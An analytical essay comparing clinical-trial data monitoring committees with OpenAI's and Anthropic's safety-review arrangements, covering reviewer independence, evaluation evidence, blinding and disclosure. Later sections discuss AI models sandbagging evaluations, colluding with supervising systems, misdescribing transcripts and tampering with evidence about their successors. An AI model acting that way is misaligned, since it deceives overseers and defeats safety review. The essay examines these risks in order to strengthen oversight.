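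A reviewer who expects to be silenced after leaving has less leverage over management. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, of July 2026, rules out non-disparagement agreements that could impede current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Any agreement Anthropic offers with a non-disparagement clause must leave the signer free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause exists. This protects a dissenting reviewer's freedom to speak but does not change the reviewer's financial stake in the company.

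### OpenAI's board committee

The directors on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) are further from the company's daily work than the SAG's members are. The first version of the committee, in May 2024, included the chief executive, Sam Altman, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it’s charting a "path to AGI"*. He left the committee that September.

In the autumn of 2025 the SSC had four members, and it may have changed since:

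- Zico Kolter, the chairman, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and co-founded Gray Swan AI, a company that tests the security of AI systems.
- Adam D'Angelo is the chief executive of Quora, whose Poe service gives customers access to models from OpenAI and its competitors.
- Paul Nakasone is a retired general who led the US National Security Agency.
- Nicole Seligman is a lawyer and former president of Sony Entertainment.

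OpenAI was then completing a restructuring that placed its business in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had to be satisfied with the plan, obtained several safety commitments in October 2025. The SSC became a committee of the foundation. Its chairman was to sit on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he could observe the company's board meetings and see the safety information its directors received. On safety and security questions, the company's directors were to consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

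These terms give the chairman some independence from the business, but less than a DMC member would need. The other three members of the SSC also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring, so a majority of the committee had duties to the organisation it was overseeing. Those directors are banned from weighing profits when they deal with safety, but the ban relies on them to keep the two sets of considerations apart, and the rules for clinical trials exist because people often cannot do this.

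OpenAI said before the restructuring that its independent directors held no equity in the company, but directors can have other financial ties. A sponsor following the FDA's approach would ask whether Gray Swan sells its services to OpenAI or a competitor, and how much Quora's business depends on access to their models. Such ties would give a drug company a reason to choose someone else for its DMC, though they would not show that either director had acted improperly.

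The foundation also has a financial interest in the company. The restructuring left it with a stake of about 26 percent, then worth around $130 billion, which it intends to spend on charitable work. Even a director who owns no shares may hesitate to make a decision that would greatly reduce the money available for medical research or other good causes. Members of a drug trial's data monitoring committee have no such responsibility for the drug company's finances.

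### Anthropic's officer and trustees

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not specify who appoints the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), how long the appointment lasts, or what would justify dismissal. Its governance rules include no conflict-of-interest test for the officer.

In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, one of its co-founders. The policy doesn't include the size of his shareholding, but founders usually own much more of a company than ordinary employees do. A founder has enough standing to disagree with the CEO and is much harder to dismiss than a junior manager. But appointing one also means that someone with an unusually large interest in the company's success helps decide whether its risks are acceptable. Anyone in the position would face a similar conflict if paid partly in shares, as is common at AI developers.

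Anthropic sets stricter requirements for external reviewers. Its policy bars them from having a financial interest in the company, a rule that would probably exclude the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) from reviewing the report that he or she approves.

Members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust come closest to meeting the financial standard for DMC members. As Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it was to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The FDA's test would allow Anthropic to pay them a fee, since DMC members are also paid for their work.

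The trust's appointments are arguably more independent than a DMC's, because a sponsor chooses a new committee for each trial, while Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors. But a group that selects its own members may come to consist of people who agree with one another, which is a particular concern if the original members were sympathetic to the company. Short terms also make the trustees depend on their colleagues' approval, though this is less troubling than depending on Anthropic's management.

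Anthropic holds the trust's trustees to the strictest financial standard, but they have no vote in ordinary release decisions, so their financial independence has limited effect on those decisions.

### The case for insiders

Developers have reasonable arguments for relying on their own staff. Frontier models are complicated, and the people who know how a model was trained may recognise a misleading test result that an outsider would accept. In medicine, the FDA acknowledges that defining independence too strictly could exclude the most knowledgeable researchers, because many of them have worked with others in their field. The problem is greatest in trials for rare diseases, where the pool of informed experts can be as small as the patient population, according to Goodwin's *Understanding Data Monitoring Committee Conflict of Interest Limitations* (2023). Frontier AI is similar in some ways,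 because much of the expertise is inside a few companies, and a rule against ties to competitors would exclude most of the people at the other companies.

Reviewers can learn from insiders without giving them a vote. An AI developer could copy the open session of a data monitoring committee meeting by having its engineers answer questions and then leave before the reviewers reach a conclusion. The reviewers would still get most of the benefit of the engineers' knowledge. This would not help if the reviewers knew too little to ask good questions, so at least some of them would need recent experience with similar models.

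A second argument for insiders is speed. They can meet the same afternoon, and they already have permission to see confidential material. But outsiders can be fast too. The torcetrapib monitors reached Pfizer within a day of their decisive review, helped by a fixed meeting schedule. An outside panel that a developer assembled only after a worrying result would almost certainly take longer.

Employees may also have a personal reason to be careful, because a dangerous model could harm them and their families. How much this matters depends on the disaster. Suppose a release adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, or ten deaths on average. If the victims were spread evenly among the world's eight billion people, the reviewer's added risk of dying would be one in 800 million, so a self-interested reviewer would care far more about the share price.

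The argument is much stronger for a disaster that could kill everyone. The same one-in-a-thousand chance would then apply to the reviewer and their children, and few people would accept it for a modest financial gain. Owning shares can also encourage caution, since a serious accident could destroy the company. But shareholders can lose no more than their investment, however many other people are harmed. And a reviewer who fears catastrophe may still underestimate its probability after years of working on the product.

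That last problem would remain even if every reviewer sold their shares. It resembles researchers' attachment to their own studies, which worried the Greenberg group in 1967. AI developers employ many people who believe their company's success will be good for the world, and that belief can influence a decision at least as much as money.

The FDA's rule on intellectual conflicts is hard to apply here, though. Doctors can be unsure whether a new drug is better than an old one, and a sponsor can look for committee members among them. Nearly everyone who knows enough to review a frontier model has strong views about AI, so a developer that excluded them all would have almost nobody left to appoint. It could instead exclude only those with a known position on the model or safety claim under review, and appoint people whose general views differ.

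The table below applies the main DMC criteria to each body. The standard for a DMC comes from the FDA's 2024 draft. The other entries reflect the April 2025 policy for the SAG, the July 2026 policy for the RSO, the October 2025 arrangements for the SSC, and the 2023 arrangements for the LTBT.

| Body | Do people outside management choose the members? | Are members free of a financial stake? | Are members separate from the work under review? | Is there a published conflict rule? |
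|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMC | Usually not; the sponsor, the steering committee or both appoint them | Yes, apart from a fee for serving | Yes | Yes, covering financial, professional and intellectual conflicts |
| SAG (OpenAI) | No; the CEO or a designee appoints members and the chair | Unlikely, since OpenAI pays staff partly in equity | No; members are company leaders | None in version 2 |
| SSC (OpenAI) | Yes; members are foundation directors | Uncertain; the foundation itself owned about 26 percent of the company | Partly; three of the four members also sat on the company's board | Partly; the chairman must stay off the company's board |
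| RSO (Anthropic) | No; Anthropic designates a member of staff | Unlikely, especially if the officer is a founder | No; the officer runs the programme | None for the officer in version 3.4 |
| LTBT (Anthropic) | Yes; trustees elect their successors, though Anthropic chose the first group | Yes, by Anthropic's account | Largely; trustees are outsiders but elect company directors | Yes, on financial interests |

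## Who produces the evaluation results, and who sees them in raw form?

A company's summary of the evidence can mislead even a reviewer with no stake in the company. Members of a data monitoring committee (DMC) meet only occasionally and rarely go through individual patients' records, so they depend on whoever prepares the closed report. DeMets (2017) warned in *The Independent Statistician Model* that a committee can be no better than that report.

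In a clinical trial, one group runs it and collects the data, another analyses the results by treatment group, and the data monitoring committee judges them. An AI developer usually does all three jobs itself.

### How trials keep the analysis separate

In many of the publicly funded American trials that followed the Greenberg Report, a single coordinating centre both collected and analysed the data. Drug companies wanted to keep control of data collection, partly because regulators would later need the data in a particular form. *The Role of an Independent Statistical Analysis Center* (Fisher, Roecker and DeMets, 2001) describes the compromise, in which the sponsor or its contractor collects and checks the data and an outside statistical group does the interim analysis.

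The statistical group receives the list of who will get which treatment once, before the trial starts. The data staff then periodically send it the patients' outcomes, without the treatment assignments. Only the statistical group can combine the two, so in a blinded trial the sponsor can handle the outcome records without learning which treatment is doing better.

The sponsor still controls the data that go into the analysis, so Fisher and colleagues recommend that the statisticians verify a few crucial facts themselves. In several of their trials, doctors faxed a form to both the statistical group and the sponsor's side when a patient joined the trial or had one of the main outcomes, so the statisticians could notice if a death was missing from the sponsor's database.

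The statistician who prepares the closed report should not work on the sponsor's trial team, because that team keeps making decisions while the trial runs. If the team is discussing whether to enrol more patients, for example, a statistician who has seen the interim results cannot give advice uninfluenced by them, and even silence may reveal something to colleagues who know what the statistician has seen. At a public meeting on the FDA's early draft guidance, the biostatistician Thomas Fleming suggested using two statisticians, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA Data Monitoring Cmte. Final Guidance Will Detail Role Of Statistician*. A blinded statistician would advise the sponsor on design, and an unblinded one would report to the committee.

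*A major trial needs three statisticians* (Pocock, 2004) includes the committee's own statistician among the three. In his scheme, the independent statistician's only role in the trial is to produce the interim reports, and this person is not an employee of a commercial sponsor.

Separation also makes a biased analysis less likely. Preparing a report involves many small choices, such as how to count patients who dropped out, and a statistician who hopes the drug will succeed may make them in its favour without noticing.

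### Do outsiders know the trial well enough?

According to DeMets, many people expected the idea of an outside statistical group to fail when it was new, because they thought the statistician needed direct contact with the investigators and with the forms on which hospitals record each patient's results. The worry is reasonable, since an outsider may not know that one hospital records side effects more thoroughly than the others, or that an apparent drop in deaths is only due to late paperwork. Pocock accepts that the independent statistician must know the trial's protocol, organisation and database fully, and wants all three statisticians to communicate well on everything except the interim results.

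A trial of a blood substitute for severely injured patients suggests that outsiders can know enough to spot a safety problem. It was the first large company-sponsored trial under the US rule on emergency research without consent. Fisher and colleagues report that the statistical group noticed more deaths among patients receiving the product before the first planned interim analysis, when it had very few data. It alerted the committee, which asked for more data. Within 72 hours, the sponsor had contacted every hospital, its contractor had entered the new data, and the statisticians had fresh datasets. The trial suspended enrolment 24 days later, after further analysis over the holiday season.

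This account comes from people whose university centre provides the service they recommend, and DeMets openly says he is partly responsible for the idea. The quick response also required a sponsor that was willing and could afford to cooperate.

The case for outsiders is weaker when the sponsor has no product to sell. Bryant (2004), in *What is the appropriate role of the trial statistician*, questioned whether the FDA's recommendation suited the cooperative groups that run cancer trials under a National Cancer Institute programme. A statistician in such a group can still become attached to a study, but the group has no share price for the results to affect.

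By 2017 DeMets thought the arrangement was working badly in some trials. Sponsors choose and pay most of the statistical groups, so a group that displeases a sponsor may lose future business. There were also too few experienced statisticians for the number of trials. He described one kind of report that ran to more than 3,000 pages in dozens of files, with no page numbers or table of contents. A committee can easily miss the most important table in such a report, even though it has access to almost everything.

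### What a committee can ask for

Under the FDA's 2024 draft guidance, a DMC may go beyond the tables in its report by performing or requesting analyses outside the trial's formal statistical plan. These include sensitivity analyses, which test whether a conclusion holds under different assumptions. It can also examine individual serious side effects, though the FDA advises against routinely reviewing every side effect case by case.

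The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, which the FDA founded with Duke University, gives committees more explicit freedom. CTTI (2025) recommends that the committee and its statistical group have access to all accumulating data by treatment group from the start of the trial. The committee may request unplanned analyses without telling the sponsor, because a sponsor that heard about a sudden request for liver failure figures would have a good idea of what the committee had found. It may also look at uncleaned data, because more patients receive the drug while the data is being cleaned.

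DeMets mentions that some sponsors would like to program the report in advance, which would make it less flexible. Any change would then require the sponsor's involvement and could unblind the sponsor.

The more comparisons a committee asks for, the more likely it is to see a false alarm. If it makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. An analysis plan written beforehand helps the committee distinguish a difference it was watching for from one it found by searching. The FDA also recommends that sponsors archive the electronic data behind each interim analysis, which allows someone to redo the analysis after the trial.

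### The same jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic

At OpenAI and Anthropic, company staff do most of the work that a clinical trial divides between the sponsor and outsiders. This comparison is based on version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP, July 2026).

| Job | Drug trial with a DMC | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
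| Choose the tests | Sponsor and investigators, often with statisticians' advice | OpenAI staff | Not assigned to a particular team |
| Run them | Hospitals, with the sponsor or a contractor managing the data | OpenAI staff, with outside evaluators in some cases | Anthropic staff, with outside evaluators as appropriate |
| Write the summary | Independent statistical group | Not assigned to a particular team | Anthropic's subject experts |
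| Judge the evidence | DMC | Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) |

OpenAI does not specify who compiles the Capabilities Report that goes to the SAG, so the people who built a model could help write the report on it. At Anthropic, the experts who assess the risks also draft the Risk Report. Both companies may separate these jobs further under internal rules, but their published frameworks do not require them to.

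AI evaluation requires elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability, which has no close equivalent in a clinical trial. A drug's effect on a patient does not depend on how hard the statistician works, but a model may fail a test because the tester gave it poor tools or too few attempts. A low score can therefore result from either a weak model or too little effort by the tester. OpenAI's requirement to test with the strongest settings and software reduces this problem if someone checks that the testers met it.

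Before October 2024, Anthropic's testing methodology was more specific and included a figure of 1 percent of compute for elicitation. The company replaced this figure with a general requirement to match the effort expected of real attackers, because it had found that specific methods could go out of date. The same revision dropped evaluations specified in advance, because the company's most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. These are good reasons, but a reviewer can check a percentage much more easily than a judgment about what attackers would do. Under version 3.4, the company still does not specify in detail which tests it will use to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

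### Transcripts, checkpoints and failed runs

The raw data from an evaluation includes transcripts of what the model wrote and did during a test, and the score from each run, including any runs the testers later discarded. A reviewer who had a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from a particular point in its training, could repeat the test.

OpenAI asks the SAG to review the relevant reports and "all other relevant materials." The group could probably obtain transcripts or new runs by asking for a deep dive, but version 2 does not mention reviewers' access to transcripts, individual scores, checkpoints or failed runs. Whoever writes the Capabilities Report decides which observations about the tests to include. If the report leaves out a set of discarded runs, the SAG may not know to ask for them.

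Anthropic's CEO and RSO can presumably see any file they want, but the RSP only requires that they receive the draft Risk Report and the comments on it. The report must describe Anthropic's evaluations of each model and their results, but it does not have to include transcripts or list excluded runs. The policy also does not state that the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) have a right to see the underlying data.

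Anthropic has one check that clinical trials lack. It must share the final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were to receive the unredacted version, but Anthropic decided that some of the information was too sensitive for so many people. An engineer who ran a test can still recognise a misleading description of it and object. Clinical trial staff cannot do this, because they are not supposed to know the interim results.

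### Ten runs and one threshold

An invented example shows how much the summary can matter. Suppose a model attempts the same 50 hacking tasks ten times, in a test with an indicative threshold of 50 percent. It solves 68, 62, 58, 56, 54, 52, 50, 48, 8 and 4 percent of the tasks.

Someone reading the transcripts notices that the model's tools stopped working early in the two lowest-scoring runs. In the two highest-scoring runs, the model found published solutions to some of the tasks online. The person writing the summary could reasonably exclude either pair, both or neither.

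| Summary | Score (percent) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best run | 68 | Above the threshold |
| Mean of all ten runs | 46 | Below |
| Mean without the two runs with broken tools | 56 | Above |
| Mean without the two runs with published solutions | 41 | Below |
| Mean without any of these four runs | 53 | Above |

Evaluators can honestly report either the best run or the mean, and the better choice depends on the danger being assessed. The best run matters most when an attacker can easily try many times, while the mean matters more when failed attempts would alert the target. The best score also tends to rise with the number of runs, so it means little unless the report gives that number.

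The excluded runs are harder to judge. If the tools failed, the two low scores are very weak evidence about the model, and leaving them out seems right. But if the tools were working and the model stopped using them, the low scores might be a sign of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing worse in a test than in real use. A reviewer who saw only "mean score 46 percent, below threshold" would have no reason to consider either explanation.

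A developer could prevent much of the trouble by choosing the summary measure and the rules for excluding runs before testing begins. It could also have someone who hasn't seen the scores decide which runs are valid, just as endpoint committees in clinical trials classify events without knowing the patient's treatment. This would work less well than in medicine, because a transcript often shows how the model did. The simplest protection is to give reviewers all ten scores and the reasons for any exclusions, which would take up less than a page.

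### Critics inside and outside the company

Anthropic asks internal critics to comment on its Risk Report, which adds some separation between writing the report and approving it. But its policy does not specify whether the critics can inspect the data behind the report. A critic who reads that a model scored 46 percent can ask how many runs there were, but may have to rely on the people who wrote the report for the answer.

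Red teams, which try to break a system to find its weaknesses, produce their own evidence. Anthropic plans to use them to test its methods for detecting misaligned behaviour. It also wants its internal red team to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting such flaws. The company can then measure its own testers by looking at which flaws outsiders found and the staff missed.

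Anthropic has also tried having outsiders criticise its reasoning. In October 2025 it published a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work or otherwise act against human interests. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the report. Both broadly accepted its conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, though they doubted parts of the argument and evidence. A simple vote to approve or reject would not show when reviewers agree with a developer's decision but find its case for the decision too weak.

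Under version 3.4 of the RSP, formal external reviewers receive a nearly unredacted Risk Report, and Anthropic expects to spend some time answering their questions. Reviewers can find gaps in the report's argument, but they would have difficulty finding a discarded evaluation run because the policy does not guarantee them transcripts or a model to test. Their published review must address whether the report contained enough information to assess the risks, so they can object publicly if it did not.

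### When models help to produce the evidence

Unlike drugs, AI models can increasingly help evaluate their own safety, by writing test code, grading answers or searching through transcripts too long for people to read. A model misaligned by its training could distort the evidence that reviewers use to judge it or its successor.

Anthropic warns in the RSP that AI systems used heavily inside AI companies could have opportunities to manipulate the evidence about their successors' safety. Once models can automate the work of large research teams, it recommends very high standards of evidence and a careful analysis of whether AI systems have tampered with much of the key material. But this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. Its own plans for that stage include collecting logs of all critical AI development work and using AI to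 search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. The logs would be valuable to a human reviewer, but an AI system that searches them may share the faults it is looking for, especially if it is a copy of the model under suspicion.

OpenAI treats sandbagging and models' ability to undermine safeguards, for instance by colluding with the AI systems that supervise them, as subjects for research. One of the protections it lists against misaligned models is recording their actions in a database that nobody can edit. The same protection would suit evaluation records, because a model that summarised a test could not alter the original transcripts.

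People would still have to read some of the transcripts. Suppose an AI system has misdescribed 5 percent of a large set, and a reviewer checks a random sample of 60 against the originals. The chance that the sample includes at least one misdescribed transcript is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. If the system has misdescribed only 0.5 percent, the chance falls to about 26 percent. Because random checks usually expose widespread errors but often miss a few well-chosen lies, reviewers should also read every transcript on which an important conclusion depends.

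Even a complete and accurate transcript may not reveal sandbagging, because a model that pretends to fail can look much like one that really does. OpenAI proposes finding tests that overcome the pretence or, if it can't, using a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored if it had tried.

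## Should management be kept from seeing results before the decision?

In a clinical trial, the sponsor is the main party kept from seeing the interim results. At an AI developer, managers and engineers see evaluation results as they arrive, and the public gets a summary when the model is released. A developer that copied the trial rule would have to hide evaluation results from its executives until a review body had reached its decision. Whether that would be sensible depends on what the rule protects in a trial and whether a developer needs the same protection.

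### What early results do to people

Early estimates are unstable because they rest on few events. Suppose statisticians test a useless drug at five evenly spaced points in a trial, each time accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The chance that at least one test shows a "significant" effect is about 14 percent. Planners can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at the early tests, but an executive who has seen a promising early result may still be influenced by it.

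People who know the interim results may treat the two groups of patients differently. *The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement*, a guideline on reporting trials that change as data come in, warns that this knowledge can affect patients' care, the reporting of side effects and the assessment of outcomes. The FDA says in its 2006 guidance that when a sponsor who has seen the data changes the trial, even for a good reason, nobody can measure how much the data influenced the change.

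Sponsors often want to see interim results so they can plan factories or further trials. The FDA advises against this, partly because plans based on such imprecise data may turn out badly. Keeping a commercial sponsor blind also protects it from securities problems, since executives cannot trade on results they have not seen.

Some committees have kept results even from regulators and funders. In RECOVERY, a large British trial of Covid-19 treatments, doctors and patients knew who was getting which drug, but only the monitoring committee and its statisticians saw the totals. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* reports that the UK medicines regulator several times asked the committee to suspend recruitment or hand over unblinded death figures. The committee held to its principle of not disclosing the figures. In a heart trial described in *Sharing interim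 trial results by the Data Safety Monitoring Board*, the funder wanted to know how likely the trial was to succeed before paying for more of it. The board refused to say, because the answer would have revealed which way the results were going.

### The LIGHT trial

The FDA at first deferred approval of the weight-loss drug Contrave (naltrexone and bupropion) because the drug slightly raised blood pressure and heart rate, and it required the maker, Orexigen Therapeutics, to study the effect on the heart. *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016) reports on the resulting trial, LIGHT. The trial assigned 8,910 overweight or obese patients to the drug or a placebo and counted heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths.

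The FDA set two limits on the hazard ratio, which is roughly the rate of these events on the drug divided by the rate on placebo. Orexigen could get approval after about a quarter of the planned 378 events if the data ruled out a ratio of 2.0, a doubling of risk. The completed trial then had to rule out a ratio of 1.4.

Somebody at Orexigen had to see the first results to apply for approval, so the LIGHT trial had only a partial firewall. A small team would receive the data and take no further part in the trial, while the company's business leaders would not see the data. The monitoring committee released the results to Orexigen in November 2013, and they looked excellent.

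| Stage | Events on placebo | Events on the drug | Hazard ratio (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent of planned events | 59 | 35 | 0.59 (95 percent: 0.39 to 0.90) |
| 50 percent | 102 | 90 | 0.88 (99.7 percent: 0.57 to 1.34) |
| End of the trial, 64 percent | 124 | 119 | 0.95 (99.7 percent: 0.65 to 1.38) |

On 2 July 2014 Orexigen filed a patent application that contained the 25 percent results, according to the court order in *Colley v. Orexigen Therapeutics, Inc. et al*. The FDA approved Contrave that September but complained that far more people inside and outside the company had learned the results than the drug application required. Because of this breach, the agency would no longer accept LIGHT as evidence on the 1.4 hurdle, though it encouraged Orexigen to finish the trial. LIGHT thus lost much of its regulatory value six months before the public saw any results.

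Orexigen had asked the patent office to keep its application confidential but withdrew the request in December 2014, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2018), or in early January 2015, according to another firm, Goodwin. The patent appeared on 3 March 2015, claiming a method of reducing cardiovascular risk. Orexigen announced the results to investors the same day, and its shares rose 32 percent (Citeline, *Orexigen soars on CV data that FDA didn't want released*).

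Also on 3 March, the trial's statisticians completed the 50 percent analysis, which showed that most of the apparent benefit had disappeared. In the second quarter of events, the drug group had done worse than the placebo group, with 55 events against 43, according to Fierce Pharma's *Unauthorized Release of Data Compromised Integrity of Study*. Investors were bidding up the shares based on figures that the monitors could already see were out of date. BioPharma Dive reported that John Jenkins, who headed the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the published result "likely false."

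The early data had contained a warning sign. Much of the drug's advantage came from cardiovascular deaths, of which there were 19 in the placebo group and 5 in the drug group. But among patients who had already stopped taking their pills, there were 12 such deaths in the placebo group and 1 in the drug group, and a drug is unlikely to protect people who are not taking it.

On 26 March the steering committee told Orexigen about the weaker results. Cleary Gottlieb writes that the company kept discussing the trial in filings and on an investor call without mentioning those results. On 12 May the steering committee recommended ending LIGHT, and Orexigen and its partner Takeda agreed. The committee also published part of the 50 percent results to correct the impression the patent had left. Orexigen's shares fell 25 percent the next day, according to Goodwin, and investors sued.

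Steven Nissen, who chaired the steering committee, said that its members had not wanted to stop but had no choice, according to TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks*. An NEJM blog pointed out that he and Thomas Fleming, who chaired LIGHT's monitoring committee, had first proposed approving drugs on early results of this kind, so he had an interest in blaming the leak. LIGHT had another serious weakness, because about 63 percent of the patients on the drug and 74 percent of those on placebo had stopped taking their pills within a year. Even a completed trial would have provided limited evidence about long-term use.

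The leak still prevented the trial from answering its question. The plan allowed a test against the hurdle of 1.4 only after 378 events, so Nissen and colleagues did not declare success, even though the upper limits at the second and third stages, 1.34 and 1.38, were both below it. A company might have been tempted to do so. They called for a new trial, which they expected to take at least three to four years.

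Later evidence is a poor substitute. *Cardiovascular safety of fixed-dose extended-release naltrexone/bupropion in clinical practice* used American health records to compare about 12,500 people who started Contrave with about 12,200 who started lorcaserin, another weight-loss drug. It found 0.77 major cardiovascular events per 1,000 person-years on Contrave and 1.03 on lorcaserin. But doctors and patients had chosen the treatments, and nobody took a placebo. The rate in LIGHT's placebo group was roughly 12 per 1,000 person-years, so the people in the later study were also at much lower risk.

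### How much of this applies to AI?

Most of the damage a leak does in a trial cannot happen in an AI evaluation, which has no patients to recruit and no comparison group whose members might switch to the other treatment. Telling the chief executive a finished model's score does not change which hacking tasks the model can solve.

The FDA considers confidentiality less important in early medical studies, which often have no control group, so investigators and sponsors see the results as they accumulate. It still sees some use for an independent committee in such a study if the investigator is also the manufacturer. By that reasoning, an AI developer could need independent reviewers without needing to keep results from its managers.

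Engineers also need the results to fix the model. A developer can retrain a model or strengthen its safeguards after a bad result, whereas a trial sponsor cannot change the drug halfway through. Hiding the results would delay these fixes. It could also be dangerous, because the company's staff may already be using the model, and the managers who can shut it off need to know what it can do. The FDA likewise accepts that a sponsor may have to help monitor unblinded safety data when researchers expect severe side effects.

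Two of the reasons for keeping results from trial sponsors also apply to AI developers. First, a tester who knows that management is pleased with a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation has less reason to spend another week trying to raise it, and that extra week may reveal the danger. Second, a developer can change the model, the test, the threshold and the launch plan after seeing the first scores. The FDA wants sponsors to make these kinds of decisions without knowing the results.

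### What developers have done with early knowledge

A developer can tune a model to a test, and this has happened on a public leaderboard. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and it differed from the one the public could download. Meta wanted a high score, whereas a developer usually hopes for a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities. A developer could train a model to fail such a test while leaving the underlying ability intact, but none is publicly known to have done so on purpose.

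Rerunning a test can be legitimate, and OpenAI's further tests on Astra led to a more serious rating. But a developer that reruns tests only when the results are unwelcome is more likely to clear a dangerous model. Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 20 percent of the time, and a developer may try up to three times and stop at the first pass. If the attempts are independent, the chance of a wrong clearance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. No public evidence shows a developer doing this with a safety test, but outsiders could not detect it from a summary that left out the failed attempts.

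Anthropic revised its automated-research threshold twice in 2026, after conceding that showing its models had not crossed the threshold was getting harder. The company said the threshold was hard to apply, which is plausible, and there is no documented evidence that it was trying to avoid the threshold. But regulators would distrust a trial result if the drug company had redefined its main outcome after seeing interim data, even if it gave an equally good reason.

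The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party for GPT-4o before safety testing began. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners. Companies normally plan launches early, but each commitment increases what they would lose from an unfavourable safety verdict.

Employees of AI developers can sometimes sell their stock, and one who knew that a model had failed its evaluation could sell before buyers found out. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this.

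### Partial firewalls

A developer could restrict particular decisions or pieces of information and leave its managers otherwise informed. One proposal is a panel that judges the evidence without knowing the launch date. Neither the company leaders on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group nor Anthropic's chief executive could easily avoid knowing it. A panel of specialists from outside the leadership could, if nobody told them the date or what a delay would cost. They would still need to know who would use the model and with what safeguards, and they might guess that a launch was near. The panel would probably help most if it recorded its finding on the model's capabilities before anyone discussed the release.

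Fixing thresholds before anyone sees results is more practical. OpenAI already does this with its indicative thresholds, though they do not bind the Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic objects to specifying tests in advance because the best ones change too quickly. This is a good objection, but it does not mean that people who have seen a score must decide how to interpret it. When a test turns out to be faulty, someone who doesn't know the model's result could choose the replacement. The developer could then report the outcome under both the old rule and the new one, so reviewers could see whether the change affected the verdict.

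Held-out tests address tuning most directly. A separate team keeps a set of tasks that the model's engineers never see, while the engineers work with another set. Suppose a model solves 60 percent of the hacking tasks in each set before a repair, then 10 percent of the engineers' tasks and 45 percent of the hidden ones afterward. The engineers have mostly taught it to fail on the tasks they knew about. If both scores had fallen to 10 percent, the repair would be much more convincing, although it could still fail against an attacker with better methods.

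Each result the separate team reports gives the engineers some information about the hidden tasks. Speakers at a public meeting held by the FDA (2001) discussed a way to limit such leaks. A sponsor can ask only whether its trial's chance of success is above or below a threshold such as 60 percent. The separate team could likewise report only whether a model scored above or below a threshold, and give the full scores to the reviewers alone. Even then, engineers who kept submitting new versions could gradually learn what passes, so the team would need to limit attempts and replace tasks from time to time. It would also have to tell management at once about any result that called for stopping the model.

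The hidden tasks would probably be safest with a team that does not report to the head of the product. The LIGHT trial had a written access plan, but the results still spread to people who did not need them. A developer would therefore need a log of everyone who opened the tasks or the scores, and the reviewers should be able to read it.

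## Who outside the company receives the findings?

A data monitoring committee (DMC) reports to the trial's sponsor. Everyone else, including the hospitals, the patients and the government, usually learns of its advice from the sponsor rather than directly from the committee. Reviewers at AI developers are in a similar position.

### After the sponsor hears

In multi-site trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health, the doctors at each hospital receive a short summary after a committee meeting, even if the committee has only made a routine recommendation to continue. They pass it to their institutional review board, which oversees the ethics of the trial there. The summary confirms that the committee has reviewed the safety data, but it does not give the results by treatment group.

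In its 2006 guidance, the FDA asks sponsors to tell it and the ethics boards about any committee recommendation that concerns participants' safety. Binding regulations give a sponsor 15 days to report a serious and unexpected side effect that its drug may have caused, or seven days if the effect was fatal or life-threatening. If the sponsor decides that the drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk, it must stop the trials concerned within five working days. It must also notify the FDA, the ethics boards and every investigator who has taken part.

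However, the sponsor has a duty to stop and notify only if it judges the risk unreasonable. A sponsor that disagrees with a recommendation to stop has not made that judgment, so this regulation does not yet apply. The FDA would then learn of the disagreement only if the sponsor followed the guidance, or later, when the agency asked for the committee's minutes. Few companies would take that chance with a drug they want the FDA to approve.

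### AstraZeneca's outdated figures

In March 2021 a monitoring board publicly contradicted AstraZeneca, the sponsor of a COVID-19 vaccine trial. The trial had about 32,000 participants, mostly in the United States, and the US government was paying for it. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a government research institute, had set up the board to oversee several of the vaccine trials the government supported.

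On 22 March AstraZeneca announced that the vaccine reduced the rate of symptomatic COVID-19 by 79 percent compared with a placebo. The figure came from data collected up to 17 February, but the board had seen later, less favourable data. That night the board wrote to AstraZeneca, NIAID and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, the government body that funded the trial. Shortly after midnight NIAID published a statement that the board was concerned the company might have used outdated information and given an incomplete view of the vaccine's efficacy.

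The press soon obtained the letter. In it, the board put the likely efficacy between 69 and 74 percent and complained that the company had used its most favourable data instead of its most recent. AstraZeneca replied that it had planned the February cut-off in advance and that the newer results were consistent with the older ones. It published an updated analysis on 25 March.

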